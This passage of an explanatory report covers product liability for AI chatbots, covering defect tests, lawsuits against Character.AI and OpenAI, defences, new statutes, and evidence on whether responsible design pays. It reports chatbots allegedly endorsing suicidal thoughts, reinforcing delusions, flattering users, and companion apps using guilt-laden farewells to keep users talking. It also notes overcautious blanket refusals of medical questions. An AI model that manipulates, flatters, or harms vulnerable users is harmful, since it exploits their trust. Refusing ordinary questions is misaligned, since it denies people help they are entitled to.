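| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew about or should have known about | Nothing told parents that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
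| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The company skipped its long-conversation tests to meet a launch date |

A negligence claim is about how the company behaved, but a design defect claim usually rests on *strict liability*, which means that the court judges the product and a careful company can still lose. Warning users about a bad design may not protect the company either, since many courts expect a maker to remove a danger if it reasonably can.

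### Two tests for a defective design

The *consumer expectations* test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It is hard to apply to the painkiller example because the user might expect only a correct answer on Thursday, or she might expect an app that remembers her lost job to remember her despair too. The company's advertising would influence what a jury thought she could expect.

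The *risk-benefit* test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and courts applying it usually consider whether a safer design was feasible. In Barker v. Lull Engineering, a 1978 case about a loader, California's Supreme Court listed the factors to weigh: how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Plaintiffs in California can use either test. If they use the risk-benefit test and show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

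Suppose the chat app had launched without passing the date of the last crisis response to the classifier, and a family argues that passing it would have been the safer design. In the earlier made-up example, 20 people in crisis each week, or 1,040 a year, got a plain answer about overdoses and nothing else intervened. If one in 50 of them takes a harmful overdose, about 21 people are poisoned each year. If the guardrail would have prevented three quarters of those cases and costs $400,000 a year, the company would pay about $25,000 for each poisoning prevented.

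The drawback is that a parent who was recently in crisis gets a more cautious reply about a child's dose. The app can reduce this problem by asking who the medicine is for, so the company would struggle to defend leaving the guardrail out. It could more easily defend not blocking all questions about doses, because a full block would leave parents guessing.

A jury doesn't have to follow such arithmetic, and every figure here is invented. But both sides would need real figures for it, which come from the hazard analysis and the guardrail tests.

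### The lawsuits so far

| Case | Filed | Main claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024, federal court in Florida | Product liability, negligence, deceptive practices | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | 26 August 2025, San Francisco | Wrongful death, product liability, negligence | Coordinated with similar cases in February 2026; allegations unproven |
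| Florida's suit against OpenAI | 1 June 2026, Highlands County | Deceptive practices, product liability, negligence, public nuisance | Allegations unproven |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | 14 October 2026, a state court in each | Misleading safety claims, misuse of children's data | Allegations unproven |
| Texas's suit against OpenAI | 23 October 2026, Collin County | Deceptive practices, breach of a state child-safety law | Allegations unproven |

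Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker and Google. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia mostly had a case, assuming everything she alleged was true. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of ways to report problems, according to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The judge dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

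The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it allegedly helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. The chat app's supplier could face a similar claim. Such a claim wouldn't free the chat app's maker from liability, since the maker chose the model and wrote the instructions.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI was defective or caused Setzer's death. The company has since entered bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

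Adam Raine was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports his parents' allegation that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is true, it is evidence that a safer design was feasible, but not conclusive evidence, because a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a veiled reference to suicide.

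The Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), signed on 3 February, coordinated Raine with other cases against OpenAI, twelve in all. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the cases. Five of those eight concerned deaths, and only two of the five people who died were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A maker that protects only teenagers would therefore leave out many of the people these suits are about.

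Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not settle any question about ChatGPT's safety. Other courts may reach different answers. A federal judge refused to pause a related wrongful death suit while the California cases proceed, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports.

Courts can order a guardrail long before any trial. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had alleged that he used ChatGPT to harass her. The order was an emergency measure and not a finding against OpenAI. The company behind the chat app should still be able to lock an account quickly and stop the same person from opening another.

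### What the states allege

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against OpenAI and names Sam Altman personally in nine of them. It uses both tests for a defect, alleging that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. The safer designs it proposes are vague. One is the same chatbot "without the harm-causing features", and another is that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists. A court may want a design that an engineer could build and test.

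Florida's deception claims are more specific. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" with alleged cases of self-harm and addiction. Florida's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) read the complaints for *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and found that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that the guardrails are easy to get around and that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion are ways to make users dependent. According to Xinhua's *8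 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and to impose penalties and damages. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

Texas brought its suit under its deceptive practices law and the SCOPE Act, which protects children online. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes allegations that closely match Florida's. Texas wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) notes that Attorney General Ken Paxton is running for the US Senate with backing from Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI. Paxton's candidacy and Musk's backing are reasons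 to read the allegations sceptically, but they don't show that the allegations are false.

Because these suits depend on whether a company's advertising matches what it knows, someone at the chat app's company should check each advertisement against the release record. Version 9.0's record lists its effect on dependence after three months as unknown. An advertisement that called the app "safe for people who feel lonely" would contradict that record.

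### The defences

**Speech.** Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's suit. At that stage, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* objects that her analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. Goldman cites an Illinois case in which the court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because speech doesn't lose protection by being engaging.

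The critics are probably right that a chatbot's words can be protected speech, but that wouldn't protect every part of the product. A court could order the chat app's maker to correct its outdated crisis hotline numbers without restricting any idea. An order to stop the model from agreeing with users would be much harder to justify.

**Section 230**, a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum from liability for its users' posts. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the reply, though a company might argue that the reply merely repeats a website or the user's words. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. However, the Garcia ruling depended on other questions,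 so a maker shouldn't treat the matter as settled.

**Causation.** OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. This defence is serious because suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the app. But a plaintiff generally has to show only that the product was a substantial factor, not the sole cause. The referrals could also help the family, who can ask why the conversation continued after so many warning signs.

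**The user's responsibility.** In its answer in Raine, OpenAI also blamed misuse, noting that its terms required parental consent for minors and forbade users to get around its safeguards. Juries in many states can reduce damages by the user's share of the blame. This defence is weaker when the company could easily have foreseen the misuse, as with a teenager who ignores the terms of service, than when an adult user hid a plan to hurt others. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

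### Product liability or a statutory duty of care

Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Goldman argues that they should not start treating it as one, because product liability is for physical goods and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says. He also warns that suppliers could stop renting out their models if they were liable for every app that used one, which would leave the market to a few large companies.

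Design and content are hard to separate. The painkiller example involves a missing connection in the software, but the harm came through words. A judge can still ask whether the fix would work without banning any particular idea, as passing a date to a classifier would. Goldman's claim that the Constitution forbids mandatory age checks is weaker now, because a month after he made it the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. A general chat app is a different case, though.

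New Jersey may settle by statute whether its courts treat chatbots as products. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that a bill introduced in October 2026 would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. The bill had passed one committee by 19 October.

A law could also set out the duty in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children, and that companies can drop voluntary commitments when business suffers. It recommends that Congress require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms to minors, conduct safety evaluations, and publish the results.

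Such a duty could prevent injuries, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after one. It would also spare courts from having to decide what counts as a product. But "reasonable" is vague, and a nervous company could respond by refusing every question about medicine or sex. Requiring companies by law to measure wrongful refusals as well as missed harms would reduce that temptation.

### Statutes the maker has to design for

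**California.** The companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so the chat app's memory and warm personality probably bring it within the law, even though the company calls it a general assistant. As enacted, it requires the company to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
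- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or urging them into sexual conduct;
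- report its crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. It requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. New York and California added child-safety laws in October 2026, so the company should check its teen settings against them before teenagers get version 9.0.

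Breaking a safety statute can also make a negligence case easier to prove, and four of the eight ChatGPT cases in the plaintiffs' motion use this theory. Obeying the statute is usually only the minimum the law requires, so showing a three-hour reminder would not excuse the painkiller answer.

The new **EU Product Liability Directive** covers software, including AI, that companies put on the European market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. The harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health, which matters for a product that can reinforce delusions.

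Several rules suit software that keeps changing. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people the product is for. A maker can remain liable for a defect that an update introduces, or that a missing safety update leaves in place. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

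In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column gave harmful health advice, telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise doesn't treat information as a product. A court will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is more like bad advice in a column or a defect in a machine.

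**The EU AI Act.** This law regulates AI systems before anyone gets hurt. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, changed its timetable:

| Date | What applies | What it means for the chat app |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age | The app must not pressure lonely users into harmful decisions |
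| August 2026 | Chatbots must tell people they are AI unless it is obvious | Voice users need to hear it, since they may not see a label |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Nothing changes while the app makes no images; an image generator would need safeguards before launch |
| 2 December 2027 | Delayed duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | A general assistant is not automatically high-risk, but a feature that graded students could be |
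| 2 August 2028 | Delayed duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Some AI toys could fall under these rules |

The delays apply only to duties under the AI Act. A toy that hurts a child in 2027 can still lead to a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

### Does a hazard analysis protect the company?

Plaintiffs already use companies' safety research against them. Florida argues that OpenAI knew of the risk, quoting its 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that unsafe requests could produce advice on committing crimes. In Garcia, the judge found it plausible that Google had known of a defect, because its employees had raised concerns in 2021 that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. A company might conclude that it is safer not to put such concerns in writing.

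That would be a mistake. Florida also attacks OpenAI for allegedly testing too little. It claims that the company squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Since many claims cover what a company *should* have known, ignorance is a poor defence. What counts most is what the company did after it found the hazard:

| What the file shows about the painkiller hazard | How the family could use it | How the company could use it |
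|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The company never looked for a foreseeable danger | It can say that it didn't know, which invites the question of why not |
| The hazard, with no action | The company knew and did nothing | Hardly at all |
| A proposed fix that the company rejected, with test results and reasons | The company chose to accept the danger | It considered a safer design and found that it would do more harm |
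| A fix that the company made, tested and monitored | The company knew how grave the danger was | It took reasonable care, and the remaining failures were rare |

The Ford Pinto shows how badly the second kind of file can hurt a company. Ford's crash tests had revealed that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and fixes would have cost a few dollars a car, but the company sold the car without them. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages, which punish a company and are added to the victim's compensation, for a boy who had been burned in a Pinto. Running the tests was sensible, but the results hurt Ford because it had ignored them.

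A good record helps most against claims of negligence and demands for punitive damages. It helps less under strict liability, where a careful process doesn't excuse a defective product. Even then, test results can show that the proposed alternative was worse. Goldman says Google could similarly answer the 2021 concerns with evidence of what it or Character.AI later did about them.

Companies also worry that fixing a product will be taken as an admission of fault. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a fix made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect, although they can admit evidence of the fix for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies it. California's courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases. A company facing suits there may see its fix used against it, but leaving the hazard in place would expose more users and bring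 more claims.

Some companies route safety work through lawyers to keep it confidential. Confidentiality can protect a request for legal advice but not the underlying facts, and a company usually can't rely on an analysis in court while refusing to disclose it. Confidentiality can also keep the findings from the engineers who need them. The chat app's company should have lawyers advise on its legal exposure and leave the hazard analysis with the product and safety teams. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant records, even if its normal schedule would delete them.

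Beside the line about 900 missed people, the company should record not just a signature but also which thresholds it tried, how many more people a lower one would find, how many false alarms it would cause, and why the executive chose this one. Staff shouldn't soften a finding because a lawyer may one day read it, since a hazard that sounds minor on paper is less likely to get fixed.

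## Does responsible design pay?

In the made-up liability example, giving the classifier the date of a user's last crisis response costs the chat app's company $400,000 a year and prevents about 16 poisonings. An executive may agree this is worth doing and still ask whether it is good business. People who say responsible design pays are making four claims: buyers choose safer products, users stay with them, companies avoid losses by making them, and business customers and staff reward the effort.

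Failures cost companies money, although the average loss is probably smaller than consultants suggest. Consumers say they want responsible products, but there is much less evidence that they will pay for them. Some of the best evidence on user retention suggests that responsible design can reduce it, because certain harmful designs keep people talking longer.

Some kinds of evidence deserve more weight than others:

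| Evidence, strongest first | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised test in a real product | What users do | Companies seldom publish the results, and a short test misses slow effects |
| Randomised experiment with real money | What people pay in an artificial market | The stakes are often a few cents |
| Share-price study | What investors think a failure will cost | It covers only listed companies, and other news moves prices too |
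| Choice experiment | Which product people say they would pick | Nobody has to pay |
| Survey of executives | What they believe about their own company | Successful companies can afford more governance |
| Simulation | What follows from the modeller's assumptions | The assumptions may be wrong |

### Do buyers choose safer products?

IADS's *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025), a summary for retailers of a Harvard Business Review article, describes choice experiments on AI products with 3,268 consumers. Responsible features raised adoption by up to 63 percent. The five features tested were privacy, auditability (whether someone can check how the system works), autonomy, personalisation and understandability. Privacy had an average importance score of 31 percent and auditability 26 percent, compared with 20 percent each if all five had mattered equally. Privacy still mattered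 when consumers also had to consider price and performance.

The 63 percent figure is the top of the reported range, which the summary gives as "from 2.4% to 63.19% for certain applications". If these are the smallest and largest gains, some responsible features made almost no difference. It is also unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If 20 percent of people would otherwise adopt a product, a relative increase of 63 percent would raise adoption to about 33 percent, while an increase of 63 percentage points would raise it to 83 percent.

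Choices in experiments like these usually overstate what people will buy. Participants can choose privacy without paying for it, and choosing it makes them look sensible. The experiment also labels privacy as a feature, and participants can take the label as true. Someone who downloads a chat app sees a name, a rating and some screenshots, but would have to read a long policy to learn how the company handles chats. Importance scores also depend on the options offered. Privacy will look far more important when people choose between an app that sells their chats and one that deletes them than when they choose between deletion after 30 days and after 60.

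In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had people bid small amounts of real money for data protection. The 610 participants could choose a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or an AI-personalised basket worth 35, where 50 coins were worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to share personal data, which could leak to a pricing algorithm that would charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase. Afterwards they could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price, so it made sense to bid what the label was worth to them.

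The label was worth at most 15 coins, or 30 cents, because that was all anyone gained from the personalised basket. People who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins for the label, compared with 13.6 among those who had not used it. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for verified protection, in contrast to earlier field experiments in which many shoppers would not pay a small premium for privacy.

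That reading is probably too generous. A comparison group faced the same possible price rise from a lottery rather than a leak, and bid about as much to avoid it. So people may have been paying to avoid a higher price rather than to protect their privacy. The experiment also limited bids to between 0 and 30 coins, so people who picked something near the middle would have bid about 15. The label was also perfect, unlike any real label. Erlei and colleagues call the result an upper bound on what labels could achieve.

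Two other results are more useful to a maker. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins, while those who had lost the lottery did not, so people seem to value privacy more after a leak. Vague risks to sensitive data also put people off. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half chose the personalised basket, whether or not their data was at stake. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 34 percent of those risking sensitive data chose it, compared with 56 percent of the lottery group. For the chat app, this is a reason to tell users that reviewers read the chats of about one user in 500 each week, rather than that the company "may review" them.

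Outside AI, Eggers et al., in *The market for privacy*, also found that consumers care about privacy practices when weighing them against price, and that better practices can shift market shares and raise revenue. Privacy is probably the easiest case, though, because everyone has something they would rather keep private, while few people choose a chat app expecting to be in crisis. None of the five features in the choice experiments was protection from physical or psychological harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether anyone would pick the chat app for its crisis response.

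### Do users stay?

In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month, Sam Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be a friend again. Users could now choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality, and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations.

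This is strong evidence that a leading company thought its safer model was hurting business and felt pressure to win users back. It is weaker evidence that safety caused the problem, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, some users found it cold, and competitors were improving. Users also did not leave in large numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million in 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how many users a more flattering model would have had, but the A/B test of the sycophantic HH version suggests that flattery brings people back.

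Companion apps show the same conflict on a smaller scale. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, and they collected 1,200 of these farewells. In 37 percent of them, the app tried to keep the user from leaving with one of six tactics. Some tactics appealed to guilt, such as "You're leaving already?" Others appealed to curiosity, such as offering to show the user a selfie.

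Manipulative farewells work, at least for a few minutes. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, they increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people presumably write very little after saying goodbye, so 14 times as much may still be only a handful of messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company could be legally liable. These effects were strongest for needy or coercive messages.

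These results don't quite show that manipulation backfires, because people actually engaged more but only said they might quit. Still, the difference in timing is a problem for a company that relies on short A/B tests. Extra messages show up within minutes, while a cancelled subscription may come months later, so a one-week test would record the extra messages but miss the cancellations. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but high long-run churn (the rate at which users leave), as one would expect if some of the engagement were unwelcome.

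The chat app's company could run its own test with a group of consenting users. When users leave, half would get a plain goodbye and half would get a friendly question first. The company would then count how many in each half still use the app after six months. The test should not use guilt or pleading, for the same reasons that the company should not try to make users dependent. If the friendly question brings more messages in the first week but more cancellations by the sixth month, the company will have learned something it would have missed by looking only at weekly figures.

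### Character.AI and the cost of losing teenagers

Character.AI gave up a whole group of users when it ended open-ended chat for minors. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025), the company then had roughly 20 million monthly users, about 10 percent of them under 18, and was on track for $50 million in annual revenue from advertising and a $10 monthly subscription.

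This works out at $2.50 a year per user. If minors brought in as much per person as adults, the two million of them brought in about $5 million a year. The true figure could be well above or below that, because teenagers may be less likely to have a credit card but may also spend longer looking at advertisements. The company would not have lost all of this money, since minors could still use its other features, and some whom it failed to identify kept chatting. Even $5 million is small compared with the cost of defending several wrongful death suits.

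The lawsuits began a year before the ban, so the company's later bankruptcy doesn't show that the ban ruined it. The bankruptcy doesn't prove that unsafe design ruined it either, because a business that earns $2.50 per user may struggle to pay for its computing whatever it does about safety. Separating these causes would require revenue and user numbers by age group for the months before and after the ban. The case suggests that an age limit introduced after lawsuits have started is a poor test of whether responsible design pays, since the company bears the costs of the limit and of the earlier design at the same time.

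### What failures cost

Some failures have been very expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Meta's $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois. Meta also shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved the settlement. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. A small maker can lose its supplier, as happened temporarily to FoloToy when OpenAI cut off FoloToy's talking bear.

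The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and Britain's Ofcom can fine online services up to 10 percent of their revenue. Actual fines can be far smaller. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* mentions a Berlin bank that paid €300,000 after its software refused a credit application without the explanation that privacy law requires.

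Cases like these are memorable because they are extreme, so they don't show what a typical failure costs. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the reported responses to 6,893 incident entries from three databases in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. More than three quarters of the entries mentioned a correction or restriction, legal or regulatory action, a financial measure, or avoidance and denial. That share doesn't show that failures are costly, because a denial costs a company almost nothing and the classification records what the media reported without checking whether anyone paid.

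Share prices give a rough estimate of the total cost of an AI failure, because investors try to anticipate lawsuits, fines and lost customers together. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. The losses were proportionally larger for small firms and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order doesn't match how badly people get hurt. Investors may care most about accuracy because it affects every customer, while a safety failure may injure only a few.

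*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average short-term loss of 21 percent. It covers five firms, so one firm's collapse for an unrelated reason could account for much of the average.

Research on cyberattacks suggests treating all such estimates with caution. Share prices swing more than usual around bad news, and different companies' shares often move together, so a simple test can mistake noise for an effect. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrects for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and finds no significant loss across the market. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3 percent, or about $1.9 billion. If AI failures are similar, most will barely move a large company's share price, but a few kinds will lower it noticeably.

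#### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. If harm to people regularly cost a company money, the company should be warning investors about it in its filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings. In 950 of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Unsafe use and overreliance, the category closest to the chat app's worst harms, fell in between. Tesla warned investors about its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of their chatbots.

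One explanation is that many of these harms cost the companies too little for investors to notice. A misleading answer from Google can seriously harm the person who relies on it while costing Alphabet little relative to its revenue. Another is that the costs were large enough to matter to investors, but the companies didn't disclose them. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right because they observed disclosures, not costs, and they leave the link to fines, lawsuits and share prices for later work. Their sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

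Companies seem to be taking the risk more seriously. The proportion of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Disclosure may even help companies, since Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

#### The price of a bad reputation

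Poor risk management can also be expensive before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared American companies by their ESG scores, which rate how they handle environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in low-scoring companies lagged those in high-scoring ones by 4 percentage points. The gap came mostly from the social part of the score, particularly data privacy and security. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between the two groups, but options that protect against a crash became relatively more expensive for the low scorers. Investors seem to have decided that these companies were more likely to suffer a rare disaster.

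Over the next two years the result reversed. Among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the low scorers and bet against the high scorers would have gained about 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as payment for bearing the risk of a disaster. On that reading, the low scorers pay more to raise money. But their shareholders did well in a period when the disaster mostly didn't come, which won't persuade many of them to demand better management. The study covered companies that use AI but left out technology firms, so the chat app's maker can learn little from it about its own investors.

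### Surveys from firms that sell governance

Surveys by consultancies are much more favourable. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) describes an EY survey of 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Those whose companies monitored their AI in real time were 34 percent more likely to report improved revenue growth. In IBM's survey of 915 executives, the quarter of organisations that spent the largest share of their AI budget on ethics reported 30 percent more operating profit from AI than the quarter that spent the smallest share.

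Both surveys relied on executives' judgments of their own companies' results, which may be unreliable. When EY asked its respondents to choose the right controls for five AI risks, only 12 percent of the answers were correct on average, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than the rest. Executives who can't match a control to a risk seem unlikely to know how much revenue the control brought in.

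The direction of causation is also uncertain. A company whose AI already makes money can afford monitoring and an ethics team, and a well-run company will tend to have both good controls and good profits. IBM concedes that ethics spending explains "only a relatively modest portion" of the benefit, most likely because that spending is linked to an organisation's experience with AI. In the same survey, 62 percent of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, which fits poorly with the report's message that companies don't have to choose between them.

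EY also found that 99 percent of the companies had lost money through AI-related risks, with an average loss of $4.4 million. That average is under half a percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company. Since almost every company had losses, including those with many controls, the 99 percent figure can't show that controls prevent them.

*Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, a PwC paper by Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025), simulated companies that only comply with the law and companies that spend an extra 10 percent of their AI budget on responsible practices. In the simulation, the extra spending cut incidents by up to half and raised company value by up to 4 percent.

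These results depend on guesses, as PwC states. The AI Incident Database received 233 incidents in 2024 and about a million organisations use AI, which gives a yearly rate of 0.02 percent. PwC assumed that only one publicised incident in ten reaches the database and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones. These assumptions raise the rate to about 2 percent. If both factors were three instead of ten, the rate would be about 0.2 percent, and avoiding incidents would be worth a tenth as much.

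Even at 2 percent a year, avoided incidents probably can't explain the whole gain. Halving the rate lowers the chance of an incident by about 5 percentage points over the five years that PwC simulated. If every incident permanently destroyed half the company's value, as in PwC's worst case, the lower risk would be worth about 2.5 percent of that value. The rest would have to come from what PwC calls a "trust halo", extra value that responsible companies enjoy in the simulation even when nothing goes wrong. The simulation was supposed to help answer whether such a halo exists. PwC also compares AI incidents to cyberattacks that cut share prices by 15 to 18 percent, but those were selected cases, and the average for data breaches is 1.3 percent.

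EY, PwC and IBM all sell help with AI governance, and IBM's report opens with a list of its own services. Their figures may still be accurate, but the companies have little reason to publish a survey that found no benefit. Investors' charts of market share need the same caution, because an investor gains if a company it partly owns appears to be winning. Even an accurate chart can't show whether customers chose a supplier for its safety, its price or its skill at writing code.

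Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the answer. The University of Westminster's *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study that links companies' attention to responsible AI with higher productivity and more innovation. But this attention doesn't necessarily make products safer, and the link may exist because productive companies have more time to think about ethics.

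### Business customers and staff

Business customers have stronger reasons than consumers to reward safety, because a failure can embarrass them or get them sued. In IBM's survey, 56 percent of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a main barrier to adopting AI. Unlike an ordinary user, a university that wants the chat app for its students can also ask for the release record, have its own experts check it and write the crisis response into the contract. Meeting such requests plausibly wins contracts, but a survey about barriers doesn't show that safer suppliers sell more.

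The evidence about staff is mostly anecdotal. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people approached him at lunch afterwards to say how much the work mattered, and that some offered to help. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI suggests that a company can also lose people who think it is too careless. Neither story shows how many employees feel this way, or whether they would accept lower pay to work at a more careful company.

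### When safety pays

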